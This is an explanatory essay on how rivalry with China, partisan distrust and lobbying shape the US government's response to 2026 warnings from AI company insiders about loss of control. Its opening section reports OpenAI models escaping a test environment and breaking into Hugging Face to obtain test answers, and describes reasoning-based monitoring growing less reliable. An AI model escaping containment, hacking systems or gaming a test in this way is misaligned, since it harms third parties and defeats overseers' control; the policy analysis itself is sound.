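# How rivalry with China, party politics and lobbying shape the US government's response to warnings from AI company insiders

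## Insider warnings and the responses open to a government

An insider warning is a public or official statement by a current or former employee of an artificial intelligence (AI) company that the company's work poses a serious danger. The companies are mostly American and build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of their staff have issued such warnings for several years. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the warnings grew blunter, and chief scientists and chief executives began to issue them alongside ordinary researchers. Most of these people fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them.

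Many of the warnings end in a request to the US government, since the companies say that none of them can slow down alone. Officials' responses depend on politics as well as evidence. Many officials describe AI as a race that the United States must win against China, Republicans and Democrats distrust different messengers, and the industry lobbies over proposed rules. Each of these pressures is a filter, meaning something that changes whether officials hear a warning, believe it, or think a given response is worth its drawbacks.

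### The warnings of 2026

The events began with an accident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July. Two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, whose site developers use to store and share code. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and they broke in to take the answers to the test. One was a newly released product, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face's own staff caught and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its tests. PBS reported that OpenAI and its chief rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced similar escapes about a week apart, and that both companies paused some of their tests while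 they added monitoring. The damage was small, but insiders, who had argued mostly from forecasts, could now cite an actual event.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a short petition, "Pacing the Frontier", about the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over designing and training their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation could arrive faster than the last, and too fast for anyone to understand it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a comparison of signature counts with LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The share was much larger among the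 companies' best-known scientists. Hardly anyone from xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, followed on 6 September with an essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026), that went further into the technical reasons. It discusses alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards, and describes two ways companies now train for it, each with a weakness. They can reward a model for behaviour that matches a written set of principles, which works well on average but can fail in situations unlike those in training. Or they can steer the model towards the better-behaved parts of the text it learned from, but intensive training on difficult goals may then distort those good habits. Since neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies on monitoring, chiefly by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Pachocki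 reported that the company's own tests show this check becoming less reliable. He judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

Two days later, on Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon believed OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but kept racing because they trusted no rival to get there first.

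Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported the resignation letter, which an employer's side would normally deny. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. These are statements of belief, and nobody showed how the 10% was worked out. The figure is not eccentric, though. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction, or something as bad, through loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) treats the warnings as serious but concedes that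 outsiders have no means of checking them.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about slowing down AI development. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could seize control of computers across the entire internet.

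Rivals responded within the day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in the evening that the direction was correct and the details were unfinished. Agreeing in a tweet commits a company to little. By its own account, OpenAI had begun training a model well beyond its best public one on 28 August.

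The best-known earlier warning, from 2024, was about employees' freedom to warn at all. That May, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign contracts that barred them from criticising the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. In June, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about serious risks. They argued that whistleblower law mainly protects people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to officials or within their company. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, favour the bill but note that it would probably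 not cover highly speculative fears or disclosures to the press. If they are right, it would do little to protect someone who posts a warning publicly, as Coxon did.

### What the insiders asked for

AI company insiders have made quite different requests to quite different audiences, although people in Washington often speak of their warnings as one message.

The July petitioners asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The tools matter because a company that slows down needs to know that the others have too, and at present nobody can check. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. A few went further in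 their own names. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that preparing for either would be prudent.

Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace immediately and to last until the companies had common safety standards. Those standards would then become compulsory, and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. He thought the best argument against this was that the world will need strong AI to defend itself against other people's strong AI.

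Coxon asked colleagues to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* includes an objection that most summaries left out, that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure it is under and that private companies should not be making such decisions by themselves. Coxon did not call the safety work fake. The objection supports some public authority over the technology but does not specify what that authority should do. Hubinger and Marks described a danger in the posts that made them famous, but did not ask for any action.

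Amodei's request was the most detailed. It had three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can inspect the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult, Amodei noted, and would need the government's support.
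3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), went further, calling a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. It proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI and a controlled pace at the frontier.

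None of the prominent insiders asked the government for an immediate halt on training, meaning a binding stop to the training of more capable models, either for a set time or until conditions are met. The most they asked for was a deliberately slower pace. If Washington never orders a halt, that alone will not prove that it ignored the insiders. Proving that would require showing that it did less than they requested.

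### The ladder of possible responses

The responses open to a government can be ranked in eight levels by how far they restrict AI companies. The examples come from different bodies, and some are only proposals.

1. Dismissal. On 14 September President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).
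2. Hearings, open or closed. On the same day Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators.
3. Reporting duties. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which Trump later rescinded, required AI companies to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests.
4. Pre-release testing, the examination of a model by a government body or independent evaluator before the company offers it to customers. In early August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary security review of this kind.
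5. Security measures, which guard a model against theft and misuse. A government could require of every company what OpenAI did by choice after the Hugging Face incident, when it shut down the research model involved, encrypted it and restricted access to it.
6. Limits on release. In the early summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.
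7. A slower pace. In a letter of 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call by state lawmakers for all frontier companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify.
8. A halt on training. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in the development of advanced systems.

The numbered rungs don't separate the responses neatly. Pre-release testing counts as a security measure in the wider sense, because training continues during the tests. A measure's rung also doesn't always match its cost to a company, which might lose more money from several weeks without its best product than from a modest speed limit that also binds its rivals. A bipartisan House bill fits no single rung because it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut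 down those systems, but leaves open who may order them to use it.

The difference between rules for releasing a model and rules for developing one is more important. The research model in the Hugging Face incident had no release date, and the harm occurred during a test inside the company, so neither a pre-release review nor a limit on release would have covered it. Much of what the insiders fear from recursive self-improvement would also happen inside companies, with models that customers have not seen. Officials can therefore adopt a release rule that looks like a direct answer to the warnings but doesn't address the insiders' main worry. Amodei's embedded evaluators would at least be inside the companies, where much of the feared harm would occur.

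### Where a warning can be lost

Officials will not act on a warning if they do not hear it, do not believe it, or think the drawbacks of responding outweigh the benefits. The last two conditions can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose an official thinks the danger is real with probability p, that it would cause a loss L, and that a given response would prevent a fraction r of that loss but have drawbacks of size C. The response is worthwhile if p × r × L is greater than C. No official does this arithmetic, but it shows why two people who agree on p can disagree about a halt, and why a sceptic with a low p can still favour testing, for which C is small.

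Unheard warnings were the problem in 2024, when OpenAI's exit contracts threatened to keep people quiet, but they explain little about 2026. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters on 29 July about conversations with White House officials on the "need" to slow AI development. A general alarm can still get through while the specific request is lost. This seems to have happened with the petition, which opponents treated as a call for a slowdown even though it was carefully worded not to be one.

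Officials may disbelieve a warning because of who is giving it. Party loyalty matters mainly at this point, because it affects which messengers a politician trusts. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that if they did not, the warnings would prove to be a bid for favourable regulation or "an election-season psyop". Trump spoke of "very negative forces" behind exaggerated concerns. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any equity would have vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that there was nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. This removes a financial motive for Coxon, but not for executives who still own large stakes, and it does not show that the forecast is right.

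Talk of a race with China mainly strengthens the judgement that a response has too many downsides. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, as saying on the day of Coxon's resignation: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He did not deny the danger in that remark. His argument raises C in the sum, because the United States would lose its lead, and lowers r, because a dangerous system built in China would still be dangerous. Race framing, the habit of describing AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must win, is powerful partly because it affects both numbers. It is a much weaker argument against the lower rungs, since securing a model's files does not sacrifice a lead, and fear of China gives a government an extra reason to secure them.

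Lobbying is harder to classify because it can affect both whether officials hear a warning and what it would cost to act on it. Lobbyists can help decide whom officials meet, but their main effect is probably on cost, when a general worry becomes a clause in a bill and someone has to say what compliance would involve. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of asking for rules in public while paying lobbyists to oppose those rules, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states.

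These points where a warning can fail are linked. When acting on a warning would require a large sacrifice, officials can become less willing to believe it. An official who finds a halt unthinkable, for example, has a motive to doubt the people whose fears would justify one. Outsiders often can't tell whether a politician who does nothing is unconvinced by the warning or unwilling to accept the sacrifice.

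### Who can act, and with what law

The president can act fastest, using executive orders to direct federal agencies and set conditions on what the government buys. Only the president can negotiate an agreement with China. The Commerce Department matters nearly as much, because it administers the main export controls on technology and houses CAISSI, the centre that tests frontier models (earlier called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI). Since the department answers to the president, a White House that dismisses a warning can also stop the department from acting on it.

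Congress can in principle do far more than officials can under existing law, but it is far slower. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility is spread over committees that rarely act together, and the chair of any one of them can decline to take up a bill. The House leadership decides what reaches a vote, and when members returned on 14 September they had four working days left before the election campaign. The Senate moves quickly only by unanimous consent. A single objection forces its leadership into a procedure that takes days of floor time and normally needs 60 of the 100 votes. A bill that passes both chambers still needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A response that requires a new law can therefore fail at many more points than one an official can order under an existing law.

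It therefore matters whether any existing statute would let the government stop a training run. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed the candidates and concluded that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation, although existing laws might achieve some of the same goals. Also in 2024, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, was more hopeful about what a president could do with emergency powers.

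The law discussed most often is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Biden's order relied on it to obtain reports from AI companies, and critics argued that even this went beyond the text. The act's core powers are for making companies produce things and put defence orders first, which is close to the opposite of ordering them not to produce something. A president might try to divert computing capacity from a training run by claiming it for defence work, but that would be a novel use of the law and the companies could challenge it in court. A 2026 Lawfare analysis found that a statute designed for steel mills and tank factories fits disputes about AI safety awkwardly, and that whether it applies depends on exactly what the government demands. Timing was also a problem, because the act's most recent extension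 ran only through September 2026, the month Coxon resigned.

The government's other powers are no better suited to a domestic training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come substantially from abroad and the transactions must involve a foreign interest, so the law is a poor match for an American company training a model in an American data centre. Export controls govern what leaves the country or passes to foreign nationals. They can keep a finished model off the market, as Anthropic's customers found in the summer, but they do not forbid the company to train the next one. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, and conditions on federal funding bind only its recipients.

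On this evidence, no existing statute plainly gives the government power to stop a training run. A president could issue an emergency order to stop one, which might or might not survive in court. Congress would have to pass a law to impose a halt that companies could not easily challenge, whereas the voluntary review of models before release began in August without new legislation.

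## The view that slowing down would lose the race with China

The officials who could order a halt, or bring one to a vote, mostly reject the idea because of China. In September 2026 President Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, all answered the insiders that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. They differed on how real the danger was and on how cautious the country could be. Someone can accept their whole argument and still believe most of what the insiders say.

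### The premises

No official has set the argument out step by step, but their remarks supply each of these parts:

1. Advanced AI will decide which country has the most economic and military power.
2. China is close behind the United States and will not pause if the United States does.
3. A lead in AI, once lost, is hard to win back.
4. The world is safer if the leading AI is American rather than Chinese.
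5. American restraint therefore adds danger overall, even if the insiders are right about the technology.

"Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in the Oval Office on 4 September, describing a contest between China and the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*. Bessent had told an audience in June that the biggest AI risk for America was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). Neither man explained at any length why AI should matter more than other technologies, but the insiders have. Coxon's resignation posts predicted systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". A government that believes this has a strong reason to fear a rival getting such systems first, so a frightening warning can make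 winning look both more important and more dangerous.

Bessent told the news site Axios that many Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, but he did not say how he measured this (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). Chinese officials have given him some reason to think that they would not pause. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the fear of an AI catastrophe within days of Amodei's essay and complained of "fear-mongering". American officials usually speak as if they know whether China could overtake a slower United States, but the question is contested.

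Bessent has been the most emphatic about how final a defeat would be. On 8 September, at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A serious argument for this view comes from the insiders' own forecasts. Suppose that the capability of AI systems doubles every D months and that one country is m months ahead. Its systems are then 2^(m/D) times as capable as its rival's. With a doubling time of a year, a six-month lead makes them about 1.4 times as capable. If AI speeds up its own development and the doubling time falls to three months, the same lead makes them four times as capable. A six-month pause would erase the lead in either case, but the loss would be far greater in the second. This calculation treats capability as a single number and leaves out copying,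 which lets a follower catch up more easily than a leader can advance. Still, anyone who agrees with Amodei that AI began to accelerate its own development in the summer of 2026 should accept that a pause would probably sacrifice more now than it would have before then.

The claim that American-led AI is safer rests partly on the nature of the Chinese government and partly on how Chinese companies release their models. Many of those models are open, so anyone can download and alter them. Bessent complained that the result is a nearly equal product "without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world". This is a fair point about criminals and terrorists, whom guardrails are meant to stop, but it is less convincing about loss of control, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were American and the company that made them had not noticed. Chinese commentators have criticised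 the United States in turn. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology.

### Accepting the danger and still refusing to slow down

Whether a response is worthwhile depends roughly on whether p × r × L exceeds its drawbacks, C. Officials who worry about China are mostly making a claim about C. If slowing down raises the chance that China takes the lead by s, and the loss if it does is D, then C is at least s × D.

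An official could agree with Hubinger about the danger and still oppose slowing down, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the official accepts Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and thinks a slower pace would prevent 40% of that expected loss. The benefit of slowing down is then 4% of L, the loss from human extinction. Suppose the official also thinks a slower pace would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points, and that a Chinese lead would be a quarter as bad as extinction. The expected harm is then 5% of L, which outweighs the benefit. If a slower pace raised the chance of a Chinese lead by only 10 points, the expected harm would be 2.5% of L, and the official should support slowing down.

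Trump has combined this reasoning with a denial of the danger. In posts on 14 September he called the fear of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" and also argued that restrictions on American companies would only benefit Chinese ones. Three days earlier, WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) had quoted him as saying, when asked about AI, that his concern was the possibility of not winning. Either position would be enough for him to reject a slowdown. If p, the chance of a catastrophe, is close to zero, there is nothing to prevent, and if C, the harm done by slowing down, is very large, prevention is not worthwhile. Holding both positions is politically convenient, because another incident like the one at Hugging Face could embarrass a politician who had called the danger a hoax but would not weaken the argument about China.

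Johnson's position depends much less on doubting the insiders. On 13 September he told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American, as eNCA reported. Florida Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a fellow Republican, had asked for such a session. Johnson presents China and AI as threats to the public that officials have to weigh against each other.

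### How the view became federal policy

Federal policy had moved in this direction long before the warnings of 2026. The accelerationist turn, a shift towards faster AI development and fewer binding rules, began on 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office. That day, he signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties for AI companies. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the relevant statutes, the revocation is in paragraph (ggg) of section 2, part of a long list of Biden's orders that Trump cancelled in the same order.

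Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days and to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order does not mention China, and it mentions AI safety only in the title of the Biden order that Trump had cancelled. Its stated concerns are barriers to innovation and "ideological bias" in AI systems. In a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described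 these steps as ending Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to other governments at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Earlier summits in the series had concentrated on safety, but Vance said he had not come to talk about that. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025), adding that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. He aimed much of the speech at European regulators, whom he accused of deterring innovators from taking necessary risks. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a complete rejection of precautionary regulation. Vance himself was a little milder, saying that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", a qualification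 that Hodges (2025) kept in a sympathetic column, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

The White House made the race its official theme on 23 July 2025, when it published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". The law firm Skadden told its clients in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan relied on deregulation, easier permits, government purchasing and export controls to secure American dominance in AI. The plan also dealt at length with security and testing. It called for CAISI to work with companies to examine frontier models for national security risks, and for the government to help developers protect their models from hackers and disloyal employees. It also called for research on understanding and controlling advanced systems, and noted that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. None of these proposals would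 have made testing compulsory or limited what a company could train, but they show that people who wanted to win the race saw testing and protection against theft as part of winning it.

In September 2026 the administration took its approach to the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of the world's largest economies. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). On 2 September all the members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding guidelines, which American officials planned to present to national leaders for adoption in December. The guidelines, published as *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), call for governments to apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate, limit new rules to gaps in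 the old ones, and consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" among other factors. The published text has no clause against new regulatory bodies, although the Star describes it as a call to avoid them.

These guidelines leave more room for the insiders' requests than the reporting suggests. Loss of control is arguably a gap in existing rules, since a regulator of banks or medical devices has no authority over a research model inside an AI laboratory. The clause about delay also concerns adopting a technology and does not mention training more capable models. The people promoting the guidelines were less accommodating. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that governments should not treat every emerging technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Jensen Huang, the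 head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm, which would prevent them from acting on even a well-supported forecast of extinction.

The G20 campaign is also hard to explain by the race alone. A country that cared only about beating China would have little reason to persuade China to regulate AI lightly, and might prefer that it regulate heavily. A general dislike of regulation probably explains more, along with American companies' interest in selling to lightly regulated markets. Some of the officials who cite China would therefore probably oppose slowing down even if China agreed to do the same.

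### How much delay is too much

In its strong form, the view is that nothing may slow American AI development, which rules out even a compulsory test lasting a week. The weaker form rules out only long delays, so the government could still test models, guard them against theft and occasionally hold one back from sale.

Trump has come closest to the strong form, though his record is more moderate than his posts. He promised in September not to let "brilliantly run destructive forces" slow AI development. But The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes his boast that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, which would be useless if nothing could ever slow a company down. He also said that his administration had stopped "AI people" from "doing bad things", without giving examples. That summer, his administration had briefly blocked foreign access to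 two Anthropic models.

Johnson holds the weak form of this view, but he makes an odd exception for voluntary slowdowns. In the same CNN interview, he said of the companies calling for a slowdown, "If they want to slow that down, that's fine", but he ruled out a moratorium by Congress because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). China would gain just as much ground if every leading American company slowed down by choice as it would if Congress forced them to, so the race cannot be Johnson's only reason for accepting one and refusing the other. He also seems to believe that legislators are likely to regulate badly. He warned that regulation could "smother American innovation", and Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, quotes him as saying of any action by Congress that "It's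 got to be done right". That worry is reasonable, and companies can reverse a mistake faster than Congress can, but it would apply just as well if China had no AI industry.

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House, and they signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and on internal and external review. Johnson's remarks afterwards, which his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), are probably the clearest statement of the weak form by a senior Republican. He wanted to balance the technology's benefits, "our edge over China" and the companies' duty to make their products safe, and he said that safety and innovation "are not mutually exclusive pursuits".

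Bessent calls the same position "safe acceleration". He told Axios that the country was in a "hard scramble to the frontier" and also needed to worry more about resilience and defence. People who hold this view have little reason to resist most security measures, since protection against theft helps the US keep its lead and testing does not interrupt training. The argument about China is strongest against measures that slow development itself, which are what Pachocki and Amodei asked for.

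### Whether any risk would be high enough

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would justify racing at any level of risk. If "the Chinese won't pause" is a good enough reason to continue when the chance of disaster is 1%, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be at 10% or 50%. Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States, and both countries would then keep accelerating whatever their scientists told them. Pachocki, an industry insider, raised this objection when he wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in what is at stake. Axios quoted the line alongside Bessent's remarks.

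The objection succeeds against some versions of the argument but not others. In the invented example, slowing down becomes worthwhile once the official puts the chance of disaster above 12.5%, so that official is not committed to racing whatever the risk. Either of two further assumptions would remove that limit. The first is that American restraint prevents none of the danger, because China would build the same uncontrollable system anyway. Then r is zero, and even a certainty of disaster gives the United States no reason to slow down. The second is that a Chinese victory would be so bad that no other loss could outweigh it. Bessent came close to saying this when he told the Breitbart audience that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". Taken literally, that makes a Chinese lead at least as bad as human extinction, which is difficult to defend because people can recover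 from a rival's dominance but not from extinction.

Bessent evidently did not mean his earlier statement that "we" cannot pause literally. When Axios asked him in the interview published on 3 October about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." The two statements are compatible, because the country keeps its lead if one company slows down while its American rivals continue. But his answer does not address the insiders' complaint that no company can risk being the one that slows down. If all of them took his advice, they would bring about the national slowdown he had ruled out.

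He also answered that the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, but that the administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory presses ahead despite safety concerns. Johnson was more optimistic, saying that people at the White House meeting had pointed out that safety research advances along with everything else. That is true of some research, but it does not mean safety is advancing fast enough, and Pachocki's account of OpenAI's weakening monitoring suggests it may not be.

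Officials have also begun to talk to China about the danger. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He thinks Beijing has grown more worried, partly because a Chinese model called Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. An alert system and shared testing methods would make some accidents less likely or less harmful without slowing either country, so they fit the weak form of the argument well.

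In these replies, Bessent and Johnson concede that some level of risk would justify slowing down, but they have not said what that level is or who would decide that a company had reached it. The right to intervene that Bessent mentioned may also be hard to exercise, because no existing statute plainly allows the government to stop a training run, and Johnson does not want Congress to rush into passing one.

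## The view that the warnings serve the companies

Other politicians question the insiders' motives. They argue that alarm about AI benefits the companies that build it, so officials should give the warnings little weight. This argument comes mainly from Republicans, although Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers take the risks seriously. Some writers on the left make a similar argument.

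### What the companies could gain

Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes three Republican senators whom its reporter stopped in the Capitol. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking is the use of politics to make profits that a firm could not make in open competition. Cruz thought the companies wanted the government to lock in their dominance and keep out new rivals. Regulation can have this effect even when the same rules apply to every company. For example, a rule that costs every developer $20 million a year could ruin a start-up but would barely affect a company worth a trillion dollars.

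Rick Scott of Florida said businesses had also asked him to regulate them when he was governor, and that such a request "means I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina suspected a different motive and asked, "Are they generating their own demand for future security products?" A company that convinces customers AI-run attacks are coming could then sell them AI-run defences.

Writing from the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money. This explanation fits Amodei's request better than the senators' theories do. A company that cuts its spending alone falls behind, but if all the leading companies cut back under a government-backed agreement, each saves money and keeps its position. Competition law exists partly to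 prevent such agreements.

Neither Cruz nor Budd dismissed the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that two weeks before his remark about rent-seeking, Cruz had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. He had also argued for both faster development and risk management at two AI summits, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *‘We Must Do Both’*. Budd opposed slowing down because China would not, but he wanted the companies to concentrate their engineering on safety. Both men distrust the companies' proposed remedy more than the forecast behind it. A senator with this view could still vote for testing if someone other than the companies wrote the rules.

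### Sacks and the share sale

David Sacks has been making this accusation for longer than the senators have. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark answered that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had presented its "slightly different view" in others factually.

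The Decoder traces the quarrel to SB 53, a California transparency and whistleblower law that only Anthropic among the major AI companies had publicly supported. The law is a poor example of shutting out competitors, because its heaviest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Sacks gave a better example in July 2026, when he objected to treating Chinese open models as tainted by theft of intellectual property and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his reasoning that American companies build on those models. The coding company Cursor, for example, had trained its product on top of Kimi K2.5. Restrictions on open models would remove cheap rivals to Anthropic. But that argument was about theft, so it shows little about why the company's staff fear extinction.

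After Coxon resigned in September, Sacks demanded a freeze on Anthropic's initial public offering until the "whistleblower" claims had been fully investigated, according to Berrien's *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night*. Berrien adds that Sacks had earlier called Anthropic's safety alerts a "sales pitch" and a "scare tactic". Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa* (2026) reported the same demand on 10 September.

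The demand makes sense whether or not Sacks believed Coxon. If the warnings were publicity, a freeze would take away the reward, and if they were true, people buying the shares ought to know. An investigation could establish whether Anthropic cuts corners or has a plan for aligning superintelligence, but not whether AI will kill everyone. In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, also asked Anthropic to pause the sale, for nearly the opposite reason. *Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026) recounts that he accepted the company's warning that AI might be developing faster than society could control it. Scherer, a critic of the AI boom, wanted the regulator to block the sale because he distrusted Anthropic's financial disclosures. He left open whether the company's warnings were "a stealth marketing campaign".

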